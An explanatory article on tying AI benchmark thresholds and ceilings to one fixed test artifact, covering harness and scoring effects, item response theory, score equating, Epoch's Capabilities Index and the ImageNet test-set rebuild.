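# Tying Benchmark Thresholds and Ceilings to One Fixed Test Set

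## What a gate, a ceiling and a test artifact are

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to measure what an AI system can do. A gate is a threshold on the score that triggers or permits a decision, such as releasing a model or adding security around it. A ceiling is the highest score on the test that a system can reach or that anyone can interpret, and the score of human experts often serves as the ceiling. In everyday usage, people conflate these terms. The Stanford researcher Koyejo points out in *Compass and certificate* that "benchmark" can name a task distribution, a scoring rule, a public comparison and sometimes a decision threshold.

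In an invented example, a company will release its new model only if the model scores at least 80% on test set A. The company also reports that human experts score 75%, but the experts took test set B, which covers the same subject with different questions. A reader who doesn't know this would naturally conclude that the 80% gate is above expert level, and that any model that passes is better than an expert at this kind of work.

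Both numbers may be accurate, but the conclusion no longer follows. Experts might score 95% on A, so that models well below them would pass the gate, or they might score 50%. The reader can't tell whether 80% is a high or low threshold, whether a model at 78% beats the experts, or whether anybody could reach 80% on A. To find out, someone would have to give A to the experts or use a statistical method that relates scores on one test to scores on another (called linking).

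### The test artifact

More has to stay fixed than the questions. The test artifact is the complete fixed object behind a score: items, answer key, scoring code, prompts, harness settings and resource budget, under one version identifier. The harness is the software that presents the items to a model, gives it tools and collects its answers. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write much the same idea as a formula for the score of model *m* on benchmark *b*:

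$$S_b(m) = A_b(E_b(I_b(m, P_b(D_b))))$$

From the inside out, *D* is the dataset, *P* turns its items into prompts, *I* runs the model on them, *E* extracts and scores the answers, and *A* combines the results into one number. The model enters only at *I*, and everything except the model is part of the test.

A benchmark score may be a percentage of fewer items than the benchmark's name suggests. SecBench, a cybersecurity test, reportedly has 47,910 questions, but Berriche and colleagues scored 661, because its makers had released only 3,000 and most of those were not in English. According to a newsletter post from the research organisation Epoch AI, OpenAI evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models on 477 of the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, omitting 4.6% of the set.

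NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 notice from the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the set) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider universe of similar questions). Generalized accuracy carries more uncertainty, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A gate on a named test artifact concerns benchmark accuracy, and anyone who uses it to judge performance on the subject at large needs the wider margin of uncertainty.

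The answer key can be wrong, and correcting it changes the score of answers that a model has already given. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces faulty keys to automatic construction rules that reward the wrong response, errors copied from older datasets, and questions with no stable best answer. The scoring code can also change the score, even when the key is correct. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) took one fixed set of answers from the model Qwen3-8B to the 1,319 mathematics problems in the GSM8K test set and applied three rules for extracting the final answer from the text. Accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37% depending on the rule.

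Prompts sometimes affect benchmark scores less than expected. Epoch AI ran the gpt-oss model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, with different prompts and sampling temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which is not a statistically significant difference on so few questions.

The harness can change a score far more. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra at its maximum reasoning setting scores 62.7% with the Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it selects. It scores 98.6% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Its best adapter score was 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage widely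 compared that score with an older model's 7.8% on the Standard harness.

A resource budget covers tokens, time, memory and processors. When Verma limited Qwen3-8B to eight new tokens per answer on GSM8K, the model scored 0.08%, because every response stopped at the limit. With 1,024 tokens it scored 93.18%. For agents that write and run programs, scores also depend on the machine they run on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) concludes that two agents with different budgets "aren't taking the same test." On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work in a computer terminal, it reports a gap of six percentage points between runs with strictly enforced resource limits and runs with no limits, using the same Claude model, harness and tasks.

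The version identifier ties these parts together. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has new limits on time, processor and memory. It has 66 tasks, down from 74 in version 3.0, with eight removed and 20 revised, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*. A score on "Terminal-Bench" is therefore ambiguous without the version number. A change like this is called a comparability break, because the same system may score differently after it. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends consistent version labels so that every result can be traced to the exact test that produced it.

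Most changes to a test artifact move scores by less than 80 or 90 points, and the biggest jumps tend to come from settings that break the test for a particular model. RedSage-Bench, another cybersecurity test, stops generation at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produced a line break before any answer, and fixing the fault recovered 85.9 points. Among the models whose scores depended on the choice of answer extractor, Berriche and colleagues found a median gap of 1.3 points and a maximum of 79.7. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a re-run of eleven models under a matched token budget, in which ten moved by at most 4.2 points and one by 10.59.

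Scores would vary somewhat even if the test never changed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) found that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. But nobody can tell in advance whether a given change to the test is harmless, which is the practical reason for naming the whole artifact.

A test with fixed prompts and settings may underrate a model if those prompts suit other models better. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accepts this objection. It says scoring should always be the same across models, but prompts and settings may differ when the aim is to learn what each model can do at its best. A gate can allow for such differences if its owner writes down beforehand how evaluators may choose the prompts and settings and how much effort they may spend. That procedure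 then becomes part of the test artifact.

### Four meanings of "ceiling"

A test with faulty answer keys has a label-error ceiling. If four keys in a hundred are wrong, a solver who answers every question correctly scores 96%. *TamilEOT* (2026), which presents a dataset for detecting when a speaker on a Tamil telephone call has finished a turn, estimates this ceiling for its own test. Two sources of labels agreed on 62.3% of the test, and there the labels were right 99.3% of the time. On the disputed 37.7%, they were right 93.5% of the time. The weighted average is 97.1%, and a system that scored much higher would have to be reproducing errors in the labels. The estimate is rough because it rests on 197 clips and one listener.

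A model can still score 100% on such a test. One way this can happen is leakage, where test items or answers end up in the model's training data or are available through its tools during the test. Whoever ran the test should therefore suspect leakage if a score is well above the label-error ceiling.

A human baseline is the score that a stated group of people gets on stated items under stated conditions. AI systems can score above it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same tasks, instructions, response format and tools as the AI system. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state how many people took part, what expertise they had, how much time and which resources they were given, and how their test differed from the model's.

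Without such details, "human level" is ambiguous. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 environments. It also sets an efficiency baseline for each level, which is the median number of actions taken by only the players who completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the metric used for models. Both 100% and 48% are therefore defensible human figures for this benchmark, and a model that scores 60% is far below human level by the first figure but comfortably above it by the second.

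Researchers also use the score of an oracle, a reference system given ideal information. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) compares a model given only the passages that annotators marked as supporting the answer with the same model reading a long document. Xia calls this oracle "not a guaranteed ceiling" because the annotators may have left out a neighbouring sentence that helps, so the model with the full document can do better.

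An oracle can also set too high a ceiling. Suppose a router sends each question to one of several models. A reference that counts a question as solved if any model got it right may exceed what a router could achieve, because a router has to choose one model before it sees the answers. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (2026) argues that such a reference can be useful without being a target for a deployed router.

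The range limit is the upper end of what a test can measure. When systems already answer nearly everything correctly, a stronger one can't score much higher. A test is saturated when leading systems score so near the top that it no longer separates them. Saturation depends on more than the questions. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort on two test artifacts that used the same games. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

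### Gates that permit and gates that rule out danger

A permitting gate requires a score of at least X. For example, a hospital might require 90% on a diagnosis test before it lets doctors use a system. A ruling-out gate requires a score below X. A developer might treat a model as too weak to help with weapons if it scores below experts on a set of laboratory questions. The arithmetic is almost identical, but a mistake about the ceiling causes opposite kinds of harm in the two cases.

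Suppose a company sets its gate at expert level, and a model scores 80% on test set A. Experts would score 70% on A, but the company borrows a threshold of 85% from an easier test. If a model must reach the threshold to be permitted, the gate holds back a model that already outperforms experts. If a score below the threshold rules out danger, the gate wrongly clears the model as less capable than an expert. The errors reverse if experts would score 90% on A and the company borrows 75%. The permitting gate then lets through a model that falls short of experts, and the ruling-out gate raises a false alarm.

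Koyejo observes that a developer who misreads a benchmark during development usually bears the consequences, whereas a system that wrongly clears a final bar harms users who had no part in the measurement. A ceiling that is too high therefore mostly hurts the developer under a permitting gate and mostly hurts everyone else under a ruling-out gate, so erring on the high side is not a safe rule for both.

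Faulty items can disable a ruling-out gate. If one answer key in ten is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90% and stays below a danger threshold of 95%. A weak harness has a similar effect. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with the official harness and 38.3% once the harness retained the model's reasoning and condensed long histories. If the danger threshold had been 30% on those games, the choice of harness would have determined whether the model crossed it.

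### Headroom and normalised score

People usually combine a score with a ceiling in one of two ways:

$$\text{headroom} = \text{ceiling} - \text{score}$$

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The floor is the score a system gets without the ability in question, for instance 25% by guessing on four-option questions. A system at 60% on such a test, with a ceiling of 95%, has 35 points of headroom and a normalised score of 0.5. Using a ceiling of 75% from some other test would shrink the same system's headroom to 15 points and raise its normalised score to 0.7.

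Every term must therefore come from the same test artifact. For the oracle version, Xia requires the floor, score and oracle score to share the same model, examples and scoring rule, and the oracle score must exceed the floor. If it doesn't, the ratio has no meaning. The floor matters as much as the ceiling. In one of Xia's examples, two systems both score 0.60, but without any evidence one scores 0.10 and the other 0.50. If both have an oracle score of 0.90, their normalised scores are about 0.63 and 0.25. Normalising two tests this way puts them on a similar-looking scale but doesn't make them comparable, as measurement theory explains.

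Headroom also depends on which ceiling the author uses. The best model in *TamilEOT* scores 86.13%, which leaves about 14 points to a perfect score and about 11 to the label-error ceiling. The difference can be much larger where people disagree about the right answer. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates that at least about 33% of the error on GoEmotions, a dataset of emotion labels, would remain despite any improvement.

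Headroom measured with an oracle covers only the part of the task that the oracle performs perfectly. *Factorized Hypothesis Search for Evidence-to-Taxonomy Retrieval* (2026) describes a system that generates several hypotheses about which concept a piece of evidence belongs to, then searches for the concept. The oracle picks the best of these hypotheses and runs it through the same retrieval and checking steps. The system places the right concept among its first ten results in 39.7% of cases and the oracle does so in 43.7%, so the headroom is four percentage points. But for 29.8% of the test facts, the right concept never enters the candidate pool. The headroom measures only the possible gain from choosing better among the existing hypotheses, and a system that generated better ones could outperform the oracle.

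## Measurement theory: why a score belongs to its test set

A test score depends on how able the test-taker is and how hard the questions are. Researchers who study testing have formulas that separate the two. The simplest is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It gives the probability that a test-taker answers an item correctly:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{ability}-\text{difficulty})}}$$

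Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between them. A test-taker has a 50% chance on an item whose difficulty equals their ability, and a 73.1% chance on an item one unit easier.

### The same test-takers on two tests

Suppose an AI model has an ability of 1 and a human expert has an ability of 1.5. Every item on test A has a difficulty of 0, and every item on test B has a difficulty of 1. The Rasch model then predicts these scores:

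| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| AI model (ability 1) | 73.1% | 50.0% |
| Human expert (ability 1.5) | 81.8% | 62.2% |
| AI model's score divided by expert's | 0.89 | 0.80 |

The expert scores higher than the model on both tests. But if a developer reports the model's score on A beside the expert's score on B, the model appears to score higher, 73.1% to 62.2%. Adding questions wouldn't fix this, because the error comes from the difference in difficulty, not chance.

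Dividing by the human ceiling doesn't help either. Suppose a gate requires 85% of the expert's score. The model passes on A with a ratio of 0.89 and fails on B with 0.80, although neither the model nor the expert has changed. The ratio changes because the Rasch curve is steep in the middle and flat near the ends, so the same increase in difficulty lowers different test-takers' scores by different numbers of percentage points.

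Difficulty does cancel out when scores are compared in log-odds. The log-odds of a score *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and in this example they equal ability minus difficulty. The model's log-odds are 1 on A and 0 on B, and the expert's are 1.5 and 0.5, so the gap is 0.5 on both tests. Anyone who knew that B was exactly one unit harder than A could convert scores from one test to the other. Linking methods build on this idea.

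Real tests mix easy and hard items, so knowing a test's average difficulty is not enough to convert its scores. Suppose half the items on test C have a difficulty of −2 and the other half +2. The average difficulty is 0, the same as on A, but the model scores 61.1% on C and the expert scores 67.4%.

The example also makes conversion easier by treating ability as a single number. If the model is strong at algebra and weak at geometry, and the expert is the reverse, which of them scores higher depends on the mix of questions. No conversion between the total scores could then be right for both.

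### Why shared items give a more precise comparison

Using the same items has a second advantage, which holds even if two tests are equally hard. Suppose two systems, X and Y, each answer *n* items. The variance of the difference between their average scores is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{X}-\bar{Y}) = \frac{\sigma_X^2+\sigma_Y^2-2\rho\,\sigma_X\sigma_Y}{n}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of a system's item scores and ρ is the correlation between the two systems' results on the same item. The last term is the covariance. If the systems answer different items, ρ is zero and the term disappears. If they answer the same items, ρ is usually positive, because both systems tend to get the easy items right and the hard ones wrong.

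Suppose systems X and Y score 80% and 76% on 500 items, and their item scores have a correlation of 0.6. For items marked right or wrong, the variance σ² is *p*(1 − *p*), which gives 0.16 for X and 0.1824 for Y. The standard error of the four-point difference is 1.7 points if they share the items and 2.6 points if they don't. With shared items, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 7.2 points, so X is probably better. With separate items, it runs from about −1.1 to 9.1 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Each system would then need about 1,250 items to match the precision of 500 shared ones.

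The gain comes from ignoring the items on which the systems agree, about 430 of the 500 in this example. X alone is right on about 45 and Y alone on about 25, and this difference of 20 items is the whole four-point gap.

The unpaired figure is also optimistic because it assumes that both sets of items are random draws from one pool. If one set is harder, the comparison has a bias as well as random error, and adding more items does not reduce the bias.

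Information retrieval, the study of search systems, reached a similar position long before language models. Its standard method dates from experiments at Cranfield in England in the 1960s. Researchers fix a collection of documents, a set of queries and human judgements of which documents are relevant to each query, then run every system on that collection. Ellen Voorhees of NIST argued in her classic 2002 paper *The Philosophy of Information Retrieval Evaluation* that a system's absolute score means little by itself and that researchers should only compare scores from the same collection. One reason is that people disagree about relevance, so absolute scores can change considerably when different people supply the judgements, even though the order of the systems stays much the same.

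### Equating and its five requirements

Voorhees's rule is stricter than the practice of exam boards, which compare scores from different sets of questions every year. They can't reuse an old exam, because candidates may have seen it, but a score has to mean the same from one year to the next. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, traces the problem back to the Army Alpha, an intelligence test that the US military used in the First World War. Its makers wrote several versions to prevent cheating, and assigned items to the versions at random to make them about equally hard. In 1941, the SAT, the American college admissions test, began using shared items to link its editions.

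Equating is the strictest kind of linking. Moses explains that it allows scores on one form of a test to replace scores on another for any purpose. It corrects unintended differences in difficulty between forms built and administered in the same way. For tests that differ in content or purpose, linking has the more modest aim of aligning two score scales for a particular group of test-takers or predicting one score from the other.

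Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, examine when equating is legitimate. Fisher (2001), in *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, lists the five requirements they give:

1. Both tests measure the same construct, meaning the same underlying ability.
2. Both tests are equally reliable.
3. The conversion is symmetrical, so that converting a score from X to Y and back returns the original score.
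4. The conversion is equitable, so that a test-taker gets the same measure from either test.
5. The conversion is population invariant, so that it comes out the same whichever group of test-takers supplies the data.

The simplest conversion matches the average and the spread of the two tests:

$$l_Y(x) = \mu_Y + \frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_X}\,(x-\mu_X)$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each test's scores in the same population. Suppose test X has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and test Y has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 8. A score of 80 on X is two standard deviations above the mean, so it converts to 66 on Y.

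Regression gives the best prediction of a Y score from an X score, but it doesn't convert scores symmetrically. It multiplies the second term by the correlation between the tests. If the correlation is 0.7, a score of 80 on X predicts 61.2 on Y, but a score of 61.2 on Y predicts only 69.8 on X. A developer who used regression to move a gate of 80 to a new test, and later to move it back, would end up with a gate about ten points lower without having decided to relax it.

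### Common test-takers and common items

Either formula needs data that connect the two tests. In a common-examinee design, the same people take both. This is the most direct method, but people get tired or learn from the first test, so researchers often have half of them take the tests in the opposite order.

In a common-item design, one group takes test X, another takes test Y, and both answer the same anchor items. Suppose the first group averages 70% on X and the second averages 60% on Y. If the first group also scores ten points higher on the anchor items, the tests may be equally hard and the first group more able. If both groups score the same on the anchor items, Y is probably the harder test.

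Nobody in the first group takes Y and nobody in the second takes X, so the analyst has to make an assumption about the missing scores. *Population Invariance of Test Equating and Linking* (von Davier and Liu, 2006) sets out what several methods assume. For example, chained equating links X to the anchor and then the anchor to Y, and assumes that both links hold in either group. The analyst can't test this assumption without the missing scores.

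Analysts can, however, check whether a conversion changes between subgroups. Dorans and Holland proposed this measure, which von Davier and Liu apply to five American testing programmes:

$$\operatorname{RMSD}(x) = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j\,[e_j(x)-e(x)]^2}}{\sigma_Y}$$

The function *e* converts a score from X to Y using everyone's data, *e_j* does so using only subgroup *j*'s data, and *w_j* is that subgroup's weight. Suppose a score of 80 on X converts to 66 overall, but to 63 for one half of the test-takers and 69 for the other half. With a standard deviation of 8 on Y, the RMSD is 3/8, or about 0.38. The overall conversion would be three points too high for the first half and three points too low for the second.

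A check like this is necessary because the equating formulas produce an answer for any pair of tests, even unsuitable ones. Dorans and Holland warn that the data rarely show that anything has gone wrong. Fisher disagrees, arguing that the Rasch model, which his school of measurement treats as a standard that test data must meet, provides plenty of warnings. An analyst can look for items whose difficulty changes from one sample to another, remove them and compare the results. Fisher's ideal is measurement that works like a supermarket scale, where apples weigh the same whichever brand of scale the shop has bought.

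His remedy requires results for individual items, which many AI benchmarks don't publish. Requiring data to fit the Rasch model also has a drawback. Moses notes that the model often fits real test data imperfectly, so test-makers may have to choose between a scale with attractive mathematical properties and one that describes how people answered.

In 1997, President Clinton proposed voluntary national tests for schoolchildren. Opponents suggested that statistical links between existing tests might make a new one unnecessary, and Congress asked the National Research Council whether such linking was feasible. The council's 1999 report, *Uncommon Measures*, concluded that it wasn't feasible to put the full array of state and commercial tests on one scale, or to report individual pupils' scores from those tests on the scale of the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the federal survey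 of school achievement. Fisher reproduces both conclusions.

Fisher blames these conclusions on the committee's neglect of measurement theory. But the committee was considering tests that different organisations had written for different purposes, as is usually the case with AI benchmarks. Under any theory of measurement, a claim that such tests measure the same thing needs evidence.

### Item response models for AI benchmarks

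The Rasch model is the simplest member of a family called item response theory. A common extension adds a discrimination parameter, which describes how sharply an item separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted this version to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks. The probability that system *i* answers item *j* correctly is

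$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

where θ is the system's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination.

When each item's difficulty and discrimination are known, systems can answer different items and still receive comparable ability estimates. Hofmann and colleagues start with an estimate of a system's ability, give the system the item that would be most informative at that level, update the estimate and repeat, so stronger systems get harder items. They tested the method by using rankings from one benchmark to predict rankings on another that covers the same capability. With ten items per benchmark, the predicted rankings were off by an average of 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for an earlier method that also used ten items.

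This is a counterexample to the rule that everyone must answer the same questions, but the conditions are favourable. All the items in a comparison come from one benchmark, and more than a hundred systems had already answered all of them. A single ability scale across the six benchmarks gave Hofmann and colleagues worse results than a separate scale for each. Their experiments also concern models partway through training, which most gates don't apply to.

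### How Epoch's Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies a similar formula to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model the score of system *m* on benchmark *b* as

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b))$$

where σ is the logistic curve from the Rasch model, *C* is the system's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope plays the role of discrimination. The authors estimate every capability, difficulty and slope together, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores.

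The slope matters a great deal when applying one benchmark's threshold to another. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, with the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A system at 140 on the index should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a system at 150 should score 59% and 72%. The same system can therefore get scores more than ten points apart on two benchmarks with the same difficulty on the index.

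The index depends on common examinees, which are systems that have taken more than one benchmark. The paper has 1,324 scores for 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible system-benchmark pairs have no score. If one group of systems had taken only old benchmarks and another had taken only new ones, the data couldn't show how much harder the new ones were. Adding ten units to the difficulty of every new benchmark and to the capability of every system that took them would leave the predicted scores unchanged.

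Ho and colleagues therefore dropped systems with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Epoch AI's current rule is stricter. It requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% after normalisation, since scores near the ends of the curve carry little information about a system's capability. Sets of benchmarks can also overlap too little. According to a third-party reference page titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic runs its own version of the index with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones because so little data connects the two sets.

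Even with enough overlap, the numbers have no natural zero or unit. Adding the same amount to all capabilities and difficulties leaves every predicted score unchanged, and so does multiplying them all by a constant and dividing the slopes by it. The same problem arises in school testing. *IRT Equating Methods* (Cook and Eignor, 1991) explains that item parameters from separate estimation runs have to go onto a common scale before anyone can compare them. The original paper fixed the scale with a benchmark, WinoGrande. Epoch AI now fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

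Because Epoch AI fits everything together, new data about one system can change the index of another. Epoch AI's *FAQ* confirms that a system's value may shift slightly even if none of its own scores have changed. One way this can happen is through the scale's two fixed points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the October 2024 version) at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the original paper, Sonnet has a raw capability of 1.97, o3 has 2.51 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which would put o3 at about 145.9. If new results lowered GPT-5's raw capability to 2.60 and left the other two unchanged, o3 would rise to about 147.1 and cross a gate at 146 without being retested.

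The method has also changed between editions. The paper used least squares, which gives one best estimate, while the current index uses a Bayesian method that gives a range of plausible values. Epoch AI says it may also revisit the two fixed points. An index value therefore needs an edition label, just as a benchmark score needs a version number.

### Which requirements AI benchmarks can meet

AI evaluators can use common-examinee designs, in which the same examinees take both tests, much more easily than exam boards can. An AI model doesn't get tired, and it doesn't remember the first test while taking the second unless someone trains it on the results or gives it a memory. Whether the resulting score conversion counts as equating depends on the five requirements.

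Symmetry is the easiest to satisfy, because it depends on the choice of formula. Epoch's formula has this property. Rearranging it gives a conversion from benchmark X to benchmark Y:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p_Y) = \frac{\alpha_Y}{\alpha_X}\operatorname{logit}(p_X)+\alpha_Y(D_X-D_Y)$$

The logit is another name for the log-odds. A score of 59% on WeirdML converts to about 72% on ARC-AGI, and 72% converts back to 59%.

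Equal reliability is harder to achieve but possible. Suppose a gate requires 80%, and a system would score 75% in the long run. Its chance of passing by luck is about 15% on a test of 100 items and roughly one in 9,000 on a test of 1,000 items. The same threshold is much more lenient on the short test, even if the questions are equally hard. Test-makers can match the number of items and repeat runs until the errors are similar.

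Two versions of one benchmark may well measure the same construct, particularly if they share a specification. Two different benchmarks usually don't. Epoch's formula nevertheless predicts scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues report an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, so the formula accounts for about four-fifths of the variation. A general capability seems to exist, at least among released AI models. The remaining fifth is the problem for a gate, because it includes any unusual strength a particular system has at the dangerous or valuable task.

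Those leftovers also follow a pattern that violates population invariance. Anthropic's Claude models tend to do better than the formula predicts on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests locating places from images. Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash does worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies have trained for different skills. If they are right, a conversion between the two benchmarks based on Claude models would differ from one based on Gemini models.

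The same problem is worse for human baselines, because converting an expert score from test B to test A requires a conversion that holds for people. Epoch's data come from AI models, and some tasks that people find trivial are hard for models. A revision could add visual puzzles that lower models' scores by twenty points without affecting people's scores. An analyst who had tested only models would then lower the human ceiling by twenty points too, and the next model to reach it would wrongly appear human-level. The remedy is to give people the new test, or at least give a sample of people both tests.

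Equity probably fails most often. A developer would rarely be indifferent between two benchmarks, because its model may have been trained on the public questions of one or may work better with the harness of the other. Epoch's own evaluations use a consistent setup, but Ho and colleagues say that results from outside sources generally don't use the same scaffold, or supporting software, for every system. In such cases "the benchmark" in the formula is a mixture of several test artifacts.

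### Trends and gates

Linked scores are still useful for tracking trends, which can tolerate errors that would make a threshold unreliable. If every value on a scale is five points too high, the slope over time is still correct, and a few misplaced systems have little effect on a line fitted to a hundred. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* presents the index as a way to follow capabilities over longer periods. No single benchmark could do this, because GPT-2 and GPT-4 would both have scored about zero on the hardest mathematics benchmarks, while recent models answer nearly everything correctly on the older ones.

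The trend also has some outside support. The estimated capabilities correlate well (R² of 0.85) with time horizons measured by METR, an evaluation organisation. A time horizon expresses capability as the length of task that a system can complete. The correlation is weaker evidence if both measures use similar kinds of task and companies train for those tasks.

Apparent changes in a trend can also be false. When Ho and colleagues simulated histories in which progress continued at a constant rate, their method for detecting a sudden acceleration gave a false positive in 38% of cases on average. They recommend treating a detected acceleration as a reason to investigate.

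A gate is harder because it applies one threshold to one system. Epoch AI says that absolute index values are "meaningless by themselves" and are meaningful for comparing systems. Someone could get around this by setting the gate at the level of a named system, such as "no more capable than GPT-5". But the *FAQ* says that a highly specialised system may receive a low index value while being very capable in its own field. That is the worst kind of error for a gate that rules out danger, because a model with exceptional skill at cyberattacks and mediocre skill elsewhere could stay below the threshold.

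The uncertainty is also greatest for the most capable systems, where gates matter most because a developer is deciding whether to release them. Their position depends heavily on the newest benchmarks, which have few high scores. Most of the data for these benchmarks therefore lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think they overestimate how hard the benchmarks are as a result.

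An error in converting scores between test sets doesn't average out across models. Dorans, Moses and Eignor (2010) point out in *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating* that one mistake in an equating function can affect the scores of everyone who takes the test. If a conversion error leads a developer to set a threshold four points too low, it will be too low for every later model.

A gate could be set on a linked score if its owner froze the whole procedure: the list of benchmarks, their estimated difficulties and slopes, the harnesses, the fitting code and the edition. New systems would then receive ability estimates without changing those of other systems, as in the method of Hofmann and colleagues. The frozen collection would itself be a test artifact, and the gate would belong to it. Using the linked score for screening takes less work. If a system's linked estimate is anywhere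 near the threshold, the developer runs the test on which the gate was set.

### Carrying a gate across a revision

Linking is easiest to justify when a benchmark is revised but keeps its purpose and most of its items. In *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose that maintainers run a set of anchor systems on both versions, using paired tasks where possible, then check how far each score moved and whether the ranking changed. If the shifts are roughly uniform and the ranking is stable, maintainers can present the versions as a linked series with separate version labels. Otherwise, they should treat the versions as separate tests.

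Suppose four anchors score 50%, 62%, 71% and 78% on the old version and 44%, 57%, 65% and 72% on the new one. Each score falls by five or six points and the order is unchanged, so a gate of 70% on the old version corresponds to about 64% on the new one. If one anchor had lost fifteen points and the others two each, the average shift would match none of them, and the owner would have to set the gate again.

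However, a uniform shift in percentage points is a slightly awkward criterion. In the Rasch example, moving from test A to test B lowers the AI model's score by 23 points and the expert's by about 20, but a system with an ability of 4 would drop only 3 points, from 98% to 95%. On the log-odds scale, the change is the same for everyone, so a conversion on that scale would be exact. Maintainers would do better to compare log-odds, or to choose anchors that score close to the gate, where a fixed shift in points is a reasonable approximation.

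A bridge also gives a valid conversion only for the kind of system used as anchors. Zhu and colleagues distinguish tests of a model inside a standard harness from tests of a complete agent, whose developer chooses the prompts, memory and tools. If a gate applies to a model in a fixed harness, the gate's owner needs results from anchor models run in that harness on both the old and new versions of the test.

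## Experiments that keep the system and change the test

Measurement theory predicts that a system's score will change when the test changes, but not by how much. Researchers can measure the difference by giving the same systems both versions of the test. Some revisions barely change the scores, others change them enough to reverse a decision, and a small revision sometimes has a larger effect than a big one.

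### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

In the 2010s, the standard test of image recognition was ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Researchers had tuned their models against the same test images for almost ten years, so the models might have adapted to those particular images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues first tested this on CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of tiny pictures, in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018). They built a new test set, and the accuracy of a broad range of deep-learning models fell by 4% to 10%. They then repeated the experiment on ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019).

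Recht and colleagues followed the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, then showed them in grids of 48 to paid crowd workers, who picked out the images that belonged to a given category. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who pick it, and it is high for clear, typical pictures. For each category, the researchers chose ten new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the original images.

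Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 points, but the ranking of the models hardly changed:

| Model | Original set | New set | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

With 10,000 new images, the margin of error on each score is at most about one point, so chance can't explain the fall.

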